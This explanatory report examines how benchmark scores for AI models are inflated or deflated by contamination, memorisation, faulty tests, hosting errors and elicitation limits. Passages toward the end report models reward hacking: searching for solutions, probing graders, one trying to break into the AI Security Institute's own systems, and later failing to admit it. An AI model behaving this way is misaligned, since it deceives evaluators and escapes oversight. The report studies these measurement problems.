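old score − new score = overfitting + change in difficulty + chance.

With 10,000 photographs, chance could account for only about 1 point of the drop. Models with higher scores tended to lose less. Each extra point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If overfitting were the main cause, recent models should have lost the most, because their developers had the longest time to adapt to the old photographs. Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They couldn't rule out that every model had lost about the same number of points to overfitting.

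The researchers' attempts to match the difficulty of the original test show how sensitive these scores are. They paid people to pick the photographs that fit a label, recorded how often people picked each one, and then built three versions of the new test set.

| How they chose the new photographs | Average share of people who picked them | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old set | 73% | −11.8 |
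| Picked by at least 70% of people | 85% | −3.2 |
| Picked most often | 93% | +2.1 |

All three versions have correct labels, yet the scores differ by about 14 points. A tester could use the first version to argue that the published scores were much too high, or the third to argue that they were slightly too low.

Even the matched version was harder than the original. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of this to the winner's curse. Only about ten people had judged each candidate photograph, so some unclear photographs got a high rating by luck and entered the new set. When 40 new people judged each photograph, they accepted the old ones 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time. Correcting for this left 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points.

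Competitions on the website Kaggle offer a cleaner test of overfitting. Contestants submit answers for a whole test set, but until the competition ends they see only their score on the public part. The private part determines the final ranking. Kaggle normally divides the questions at random, so the two parts should be equally hard, and a large gap between the scores would suggest overfitting.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little overfitting, typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy even among the best submissions. The exceptions mostly had an unusual data split or very little test data, such as a public part with 90 questions or recordings from only seven people.

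These results are reassuring about repeated testing, but they are weak evidence about contamination, because Kaggle's contestants never had the answers. Moritz Hardt, who worked on the Kaggle study, argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that benchmarks have been reliable mainly for ranking models, since absolute scores often change from one dataset to another. He thinks training on the web now threatens the rankings too, because a worse model may have had more practice on the test. He proposes training every model on the same practice material just before testing it. Outsiders can do this only with models whose developers allow further training.

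### New problems for GSM8K

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. To see whether language models had memorised it, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 similar problems without help from AI. They called the new set GSM1k and kept it private.

Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers, then checked the difficulty in three ways:

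- They showed people four old problems and one new one. People found the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would have succeeded 20% of the time.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 new ones.
- Two language models that were too old to have seen GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

None of these checks is conclusive. With fourteen people, a moderate difference in difficulty could easily go unnoticed, and the old models were probably too weak to solve many problems in either set. The results from newer models are better evidence. Claude models scored slightly higher on the new problems than on the old ones, which would be surprising if the new ones were much harder.

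Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The drops were most consistent in Microsoft's Phi models and in those of the French company Mistral. But the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

A model whose score doesn't drop on unseen questions may still have been trained on contaminated data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that Mistral filtered the data more carefully for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models can solve the problems whether or not they have seen them. In that case, contamination would add little to their scores.

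They also tested whether memorisation explained the drops. For each model, they calculated the average log-probability per character it assigned to GSM8K, which tends to be higher for text from the training data. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a model trained with automatic feedback on its reasoning, had one of the largest drops but a fairly low log-probability. Its training may have taught it how to solve GSM8K problems without including the problems themselves. The Llemma models had seen a few GSM8K problems in training but showed almost no drop.

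### What a control group can separate

A model can score lower on new questions because of contamination, other forms of overfitting, a change in difficulty or chance. Testing a second model that can't have seen the old or new questions helps to isolate the change in difficulty. Suppose the first model scores 90% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones, while the second scores 88% and 84%. The new questions are then probably about 4 points harder, which leaves about 6 points for contamination and other overfitting.

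Subtracting a control model's drop only works if the control has similar abilities to the model being tested. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points and the weakest lost 12.5 on the same new images. Subtracting the weaker model's drop from the stronger one's would give −9.6 points, which makes no sense as a measure of overfitting. Good controls are hard to find for the newest models because models old enough to be uncontaminated are usually much weaker.

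People can serve as a control for difficulty because they can't have memorised the test, but they may not find the same questions hard as models do. Recht and colleagues found that people did about equally well on the old and new CIFAR-10 images. Models did worse on the new ones, and the pattern across models suggests that these images were harder for classifiers but not for people. A tester who used people as the control would have ruled out that explanation and blamed the whole drop on overfitting.

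Comparing scores with those on unseen questions can't separate contamination from other overfitting. A model trained on the test questions and one merely chosen for its test score could both score 6 points higher on the test than on unseen questions. To tell the two cases apart, testers need evidence about what the model has memorised.

### Questions dated after training

Testers can avoid writing their own questions by using ones created after the model's training cutoff, the date of its newest training data. *JFinBench* (2026), for example, takes its questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese financial certification exams, all held after the reported cutoffs of the models it tests.

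Outsiders have to trust the reported cutoff, which weakens the comparison. *JFinBench* warns that developers may use data from after that cutoff in post-training, when they teach a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. New questions may also resemble old ones, and they stay new for only a few months.

If a model does worse on questions from after its cutoff, the later questions may be harder. A model with a later cutoff can serve as a control. Suppose model A, with training data through 2024, scores 60% on tasks from 2024 and 45% on tasks from 2025. Model B, with training data through 2025, scores 62% and 60% on the same tasks. B's training data could include tasks from both years, so its 2-point drop suggests that the 2025 tasks are only slightly harder. Difficulty would then explain about 2 points of A's 15-point drop, leaving about 13 unexplained.

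Contamination is only one possible explanation for those 13 points. Another is that Model A does not know about software released in 2025, which would be a real limitation for its users but would not mean that its 2024 score was inflated. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes a similar check, which uses a second benchmark as the control and tests whether scores on the first rise unusually after the first is released.

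### Probes for memorised text

The most direct sign of contamination is a model that reproduces test material it wasn't given during the evaluation. OpenAI looked for this in SWE-bench Verified after noticing that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written, since the tasks' tests require details that the descriptions leave out.

For each task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the task's number, description and tests, as well as the human programmer's fix. Over 15 turns, it could change its questions and write the beginning of the other model's answer. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the other model had revealed. For strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the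 published examples.

All three models reproduced parts of some fixes or task descriptions. Given a short piece of one description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact code change, including the class and method names. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix from the task's number alone. OpenAI also ran the probe on SWE-bench Pro, where recall was much rarer and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

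A contamination probe can give false alarms when the model can guess the missing text. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether three leading models could reconstruct parts of questions that they shouldn't be able to infer from the rest. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks, but they guessed some of the new ones, possibly because the answer options followed a pattern. The success rate on new questions therefore gives a baseline for guessing.

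An earlier version of the same model can also provide a baseline. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, with its predecessor, Kimi K3, on Terminal-Bench 4.0. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but gives no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro included all four ranges from the hidden tests. A musician could guess typical ranges, so this case alone proves little. But K3.1 Pro stated such hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on only 1. An AI judge made these counts, and each model had only one attempt per task.

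An earlier report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, which Qin and colleagues describe, gives stronger evidence that the model was remembering rather than guessing. When Schaeffer and Räuker changed a task file to contradict one of the hidden rules, K3.1 kept following the old rule.

Finding no memorised text doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated. A different question might have revealed some, and a model can benefit from having seen a solution without being able to reproduce it.

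### From recall to the size of the inflation

OpenAI's probe shows that contamination exists, but not how many points it adds. The inflation is

share of tasks leaked × (success rate on them with the leak − success rate without it).

A probe can give a rough estimate of how many tasks leaked, but not of how much the leak raised a model's score. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts reveal SWE-bench Verified descriptions to models piece by piece and check the replies for details not yet revealed. Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks. Suppose 65% of tasks leaked and a model solves 80% of those. If it could have solved 75% of them without the leak, its overall score is inflated by about 3 points. If it could have solved only 40%, the inflation is 26 points.

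OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that each model recalled. It says that models which have seen a problem are more likely to solve it, but not how much more likely. The 31 almost impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, but this isn't a good estimate of the inflation. It could be too high because GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the missing details, or too low because memory may also have helped it on ordinary tasks.

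Qin and colleagues calculated something closer to an upper limit. They gave four base models (models before post-training) a few solved examples and a question, then let them keep writing. Some produced other questions from the same test, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of the HumanEval programming problems with their official solutions, and reproduced the misspelling "examble" in one of them. Qin and colleagues then marked every leaked question as wrong and recalculated the average score on 20 benchmarks.

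| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but this assumes it couldn't have solved any of the leaked questions by itself. Its score on HumanEval drops from 100% to 3.7%, which is surely far below its real ability. If all four models could have solved about two-thirds of their leaked questions unaided, ERNIE would still be first. The results show severe contamination in ERNIE, but they don't establish which model is best.

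The small corrections for DeepSeek and Hy3 partly reflect false positives. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but that test is built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model given one sentence can often produce the other. These false positives account for up to 0.6 of the 1.5 points DeepSeek lost.

A better way to estimate the inflation is to change the tasks so that memory no longer helps. Qin and colleagues tested two models on 89 programming tasks and on modified versions of them from a benchmark called MaxxBench. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 13.3 points lower on the modified versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 15.8 points lower. The researchers take this as a sign of overfitting, but without a control, the modified tasks may simply be harder. The similar size of the two drops would fit that explanation too.

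Chen and colleagues disguised the tasks in SWE-bench Verified while trying to keep their difficulty constant. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote some of it without changing what it does. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, could become `LedgerSuite`. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest drop, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was measured on 300 tasks chosen for the strongest signs of recall, so it probably overstates the effect on the whole benchmark.

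As a control, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4 mini. Its score on them stayed at 17.27%, or 19 solved tasks, while its score on SWE-bench Verified had fallen from 46.8% to 35.6%. This suggests that the disguise doesn't make tasks much harder, but the control is small. A proportional drop on the new tasks would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The number of actions the model took supports their conclusion more clearly, because the disguise increased it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks.

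Most of the effect came from changing the names, which lowered the scores of three models by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug reports lowered them by at most 2 points. The models therefore seem to benefit more from knowing the code of popular projects than from remembering the exact wording of the reports. The original score may be fair for a programmer who works on Django, because the model's knowledge of that code will help there too, but the score on the disguised version is probably the better forecast for someone with a private codebase.

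## Audits of whether a passing answer is a correct one

A model can get credit for a wrong answer even on a task it has never seen before. Auditors look for such errors by asking experts to review the answers or by running stricter tests on them. They also find correct answers that were marked wrong.

### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether software projects would accept model-written fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four maintainers (the programmers who decide which changes go into a project) from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

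METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change. The maintainers either accepted the change or gave their main reason for rejecting it, for example that it didn't fix the problem, broke other code or was badly written.

Maintainers may also reject good code, because they differ in taste and strictness. To measure this, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

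After this correction, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the correction. With the corrected rate, maintainers would reject a little over 40% of the passing changes, a share METR describes as roughly half.

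The correction is uncertain, because a rate based on 47 changes has a standard error of about 7 points. The gap would be about 20 points if the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human changes were 61%, and about 27 if it were 75%. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which were already in their projects. If that made them more lenient, the true gap is smaller.

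METR warns that each agent had only one attempt, while a human programmer whose change is rejected usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable changes, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the style problems. The gap matters most to someone who wants to merge a model's first attempt without editing it.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. This sevenfold difference comes from the same reviews as the 24-point gap, though it sounds far worse. The estimates are rough because few SWE-bench tasks take people very long.

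### Wrong fixes that pass the tests

Maintainers reject some fixes that work, so METR's gap doesn't show how many passing fixes are wrong. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) tested whether the passing fixes from three programming agents were correct. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human programmer changed along with the original fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing fixes failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

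The researchers then had a language model write new tests to find behavioral differences between the agent's fix and the human one. It found differences for 29.6% of the passing fixes. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so the researchers examined 77 of these fixes by hand and judged 22 of them to be definitely wrong. Combining both checks, they estimated that about 11% of passing fixes were wrong and that this had inflated the scores by about 6 points.

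One of the wrong fixes was for SymPy. A user had reported that, when automatic evaluation was off, SymPy wrongly rejected the point (1, 2) as having imaginary coordinates. The human programmer corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the agent made SymPy skip the check whenever evaluation was off. The agent's change stopped the error but also let users create points that did have imaginary coordinates. The benchmark's tests didn't try such a point.

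In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect by writing tests designed to catch wrong fixes. They had a language model produce fixes that passed the existing tests but contained subtle mistakes, then added tests that those fixes failed. They ran the new tests on 11,041 previously passing fixes from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, and 2,184 of them (about 20%) failed. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average. The leading agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and into fifth place.

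Some of these rejections are debatable. One task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The human programmer's version first converts the password to text, in case someone has entered it as a number. The original test used only a text password, and 25 fixes without the conversion passed it. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong. But the task description, as they summarize it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so the new test may require something the model had no reason to provide. They tried to relax tests that were too closely tied to the human fix, but they relied on language models to find those tests.

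UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the tests, produced a far lower estimate. It found that weak tests caused a 2.3% overestimate on SWE-bench Verified, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). The estimates are higher when the check is stricter.

| What counts as a correct fix | Average overstatement on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| It passes UTBoost's additional tests | 2.3% |
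| It passes all the project's tests and isn't clearly wrong on inspection | about 6 points |
| It passes tests designed to catch subtle mistakes | 14.6 points |
| A maintainer would merge it, after METR's correction | 24.2 points |

Part of the spread comes from the studies' use of different agents, since an agent with a higher score has more passing fixes that an audit can reject. Most of the spread probably comes from the different standards. The 6-point estimate is the most useful for judging whether a model fixed the reported problem, because people inspected the doubtful cases and counted only clear mistakes. It may still be too low, since neither the projects' tests nor the new tests will have exposed every mistake.

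### Correct fixes that fail the tests

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI looked for faults that make scores too low. It ran its model o3 on every task 64 times and selected 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

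In 49 of the 82, the tests require a particular way of writing the fix. For example, a user of the code checker Pylint asks for its diagrams to include Python's type hints. The tests try to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that names the function differently will fail.

In another 26 tasks, the tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, one human fix for SymPy solved three problems with the same function, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 7 tasks had various other faults.

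If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks by working honestly from the description and the code, the highest honest score would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%.

Mythos 5's score of 95.5% is well above this limit. Even if it solved all 418 other tasks, it must have passed about 60 of the faulty ones. Some of those passes may come from contamination. The limit also isn't exact. OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model can sometimes guess a name that a programmer would naturally choose.

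A score above 84% therefore isn't proof of cheating, but differences above that level are weak evidence of differences in programming ability. The three models that led Vals AI's ranking in September 2026 all scored above 96%, so their order may depend on which was best at guessing or remembering what the faulty tests required.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five software engineers checked each flagged task, which identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation.

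Some of the faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

Some of the broken tasks can make scores too high rather than too low. The engineers named weak tests, which let an incomplete fix pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI-assisted review put this at 4.1%. By either review, about 24% of the tasks have other faults, which mostly make them harder to pass. Those faults would limit an honest solver to about 76%, but OpenAI says that the best models had reached 80.3%. Some models may have copied answers. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were taking the solution from a project's saved history.

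### How the choice of tasks affects an audit

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was bound to find mainly faults that lower scores, because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed. Models tend to pass tasks with weak tests, so such tasks would rarely have entered the sample.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a February 2026 blog post, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The audit found many tests that were too lenient, including some that barely checked the requested feature. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. The auditor relied on Claude for much of the analysis, so the individual judgments deserve some caution, but the random sampling does not favor either kind of fault.

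Correcting only the failed tasks can make a score less accurate. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 80 have sound tests, 10 have tests that nobody can pass and 10 have tests that accept any serious attempt. A model that correctly solves 70% of each group will pass 56 of the sound tasks, none of the impossible ones and all 10 of the lenient ones.

| What the auditor corrects | Model's score |
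|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% |
| Impossible tests only | 73% |
| Impossible and lenient tests | 70% |

The original score was 4 points too low. Auditing only the failures would replace it with a score 3 points too high, even though every correction was justified.

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark for agents that build data pipelines, concluded that the original benchmark underestimated AI agents, but it examined only the tasks that one agent had failed. Its classification of the faults was fairly reliable, since annotators who checked a sample of 50 cases agreed closely on whether the agent or the benchmark was to blame (kappa = 0.85). That agreement is not evidence about faults in the tasks that the agent passed.

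Auditors can avoid this problem by drawing tasks at random or by checking passes and failures equally closely.

### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

Mathematics benchmarks with a single final answer don't need hidden tests, but the answer key can be wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the figure rose to 42%.

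Epoch AI released the corrected version on June 12. In the three easier tiers, it corrected 123 of the 300 problems and removed 5. In the hardest tier, it corrected 12 of the 50 and removed 7. Errors were about as common in the easier tiers (43%) as in the hardest (38%).

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly the same. We would expect this from errors in an answer key, because a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit, while a model that makes a mistake is unlikely to match the key's wrong answer. If every error had made the correct answer count as wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only 58% on the old version.

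Smaller benchmarks have similar problems. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used language models to audit ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects. Some made a task unsolvable, and others caused the grader to reject correct solutions.

### Passing without doing the task

The errors described so far come from graders misjudging honest attempts. A model can also satisfy the grader on purpose without doing the task, for example by finding the answer online or changing the program that calculates the score. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, April 2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, obtained near-perfect scores on several benchmarks without solving any tasks.

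Models also cheat on evaluations without anyone asking them to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer systems and find a hidden string of characters. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat on these tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the testing software for the answer. In one case, a setup error by AISI made the task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

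In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, published cheating rates for 20 models from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%.

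Small differences between these rates mean little. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of Astra or of Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which had a rate of 8.0%. Rates also vary widely between models from the same company, such as the two from Google. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

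A cheating rate is not the number of points to subtract from a benchmark score. Gray Swan counts some behaviour that wouldn't fool a benchmark's tests. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Cheating raises a score only when the model would otherwise have failed and the grader doesn't notice. The inflation is

share of tasks the model can't solve honestly × share of those on which it cheats × share of those cheats that the grader accepts.

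If a model can solve 60% of tasks honestly, cheats on half of the rest and gets away with it half the time, its score will be 10 points too high. A model that cheats in 0.8% of all runs can gain at most 0.8 points. But the rate on a particular benchmark may differ from Gray Swan's, because it depends on the opportunities to cheat and the instructions the model is given.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models, in which agents received tasks and a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

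A harness in which several agents share their work could therefore turn one successful cheat into many. The usual standard error would also be too small, because its calculation assumes that the result on one task doesn't affect another.

Evaluators can remove cheating from a score by reading the transcripts, the records of what the model did. AISI does this by hand for all the capability results it publishes and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has inflated them. Evaluators can't rely on models to report their own cheating. When AISI asked models about it, the models didn't consistently admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

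The US standards agency NIST used an AI tool to search old transcripts from agent benchmarks and had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported. Some agents had obtained information that the task wasn't meant to give them, including on SWE-bench Verified. NIST warns that its tool may have missed other cases. Outsiders can check a developer's own score this way only if the developer shares the transcripts.

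## Evidence that a reported score can be too low

Subtracting a few points from every developer's score would make some scores less accurate. Faulty tests that reject correct answers already lower many scores, and an outside evaluator may get a lower result because of its own mistakes.

### Errors by hosting companies

Many companies host open-weight models and sell access to them, and outside testers often use one of these hosts. Epoch AI ran five open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, changing only the host, and every model's score differed between hosts.

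Many of the differences came from problems in serving the models, not from the models' abilities. Some hosts refused requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty answers or cut answers off before the advertised maximum length. When Epoch reached Amazon's service through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts, the correct reasoning-effort setting didn't get through, so OpenAI's gpt-oss scored the same at all three effort levels. Epoch retried each failed question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed.

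Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions correctly, but the host randomly fails to return 8% of its answers. A tester who marks those answers wrong will report 0.92 × 80%, or 73.6%. If the developer reported 80%, readers may conclude that its score was about 6 points too high, when it was right. Dividing the tester's score by 0.92 recovers the true score because the failures are random. Cut-off answers are harder to correct for, because they tend to occur on questions that need long reasoning, and the model would have got some of those wrong anyway.

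Poor hosting affects new models most. Epoch found that hosts ran GLM-4.6, then a recent release, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Outside testers want to publish soon after a launch, so their first scores are more likely to be too low than their later ones. They could compare against the developer's own service, but it often protects data less well, so testers with private questions may avoid it.

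Testers also check a host by trying to reproduce known scores. This is sensible, but it gives them a reason to look for faults when their score is below the developer's and to stop looking when it matches. Some of the agreement between developers' scores and outsiders' scores may come from this one-sided search.

Hosting faults matter less for closed models because testers usually reach them through the developer's own service. For example, such faults are unlikely to explain the gap in o3's FrontierMath scores.

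### Limits on the model's budget

Testers cap the number of tokens a model may use on each task, and a low cap can hide ability. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues raised the caps on five benchmarks for six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The benchmarks included Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert questions from many subjects, and HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations.

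| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are rough estimates. They varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is between one and two problems. The scoring was also generous, because a model could submit up to 999 answers to a question and got credit if any was right. A larger budget therefore also allowed more guesses. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. Someone who needs a single answer would probably gain less.

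AISI, where most of these researchers work, had set its own token caps too low for some purposes. It had allowed models 2.5 million tokens per task when estimating their time horizons, meaning the length of hacking task they can complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million increased one model's time horizon at an 80% success rate from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

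The change looks smaller when measured as a success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the larger budget cost about $10 on average. Most criminals could afford that, so a score from a smaller budget would understate the risk.

### Tests where a high score is unwelcome

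A developer usually wants a high score on a programming benchmark, but a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can bring restrictions. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

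Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out this level and had expanded its testing of safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to bypass its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers high-risk. Restrictions like these can put off legitimate security customers, which gives a developer a reason to prefer a lower score.

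An engineer who expects a low score on a hacking test has little reason to look for a broken tool when the model fails. A developer can also stop elicitation early and defend the decision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that testers should look for the score a model could reach with about as much extra work as a motivated criminal would do, but also that some further improvement is always possible and nobody has established how much effort is enough.

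The blog post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do too little elicitation and so underestimate their models' capabilities. It also argues that the companies publish too little for outsiders to tell how serious the problem is. The post is therefore better evidence that the reports are incomplete than that the scores are too low by any particular amount.

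Safeguards can lower the scores further, because a refusal counts as a failure even when the model could have done the task. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends that companies report results both with and without safeguards. Results with safeguards are relevant to ordinary use, while results without them are relevant to what could happen if somebody bypassed the safeguards or stole the model.

### How much later work has raised scores

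Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, give two examples of hacking scores that rose sharply after someone improved the harness. On Meta's CyberSecEval 2, the success rate went from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, and from 24% to 76% on more advanced memory errors. On InterCode-CTF, a set of tasks at about high-school level, GPT-4o went from 40% to 92% after five weeks of work.

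*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes the methods behind the InterCode-CTF result: different prompts, more tools and several attempts at each task. Some of the gain may come from counting more attempts, but the methods were simple enough for an attacker to find too. The original 40% came from academic researchers, not OpenAI, so it is evidence that testers can easily miss an ability, but not that developers hide one.

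Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research also invited other teams to compete in a contest in March 2025. They chose 20 hacking challenges and expected an AI agent to solve about half, but four of the seven agents solved 19. Palisade's own specialised harness solved 14, while its other entry, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool Claude Code with a suitable prompt, solved 19. One team spent about 500 hours on its harness and another spent 17, and both solved 19.

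A week later, the same Palisade researchers greatly underestimated what AI could do in a larger contest. Their Claude Code entry solved 5 of the 62 challenges, while the best AI team solved 20. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade hadn't designed its harness for that. If Palisade had been the only tester, its score would have looked like the limit of what AI could do.

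Choosing the best of many teams also introduces the winner's curse, but that can't explain much of the first contest's result, because four agents reached the same score.

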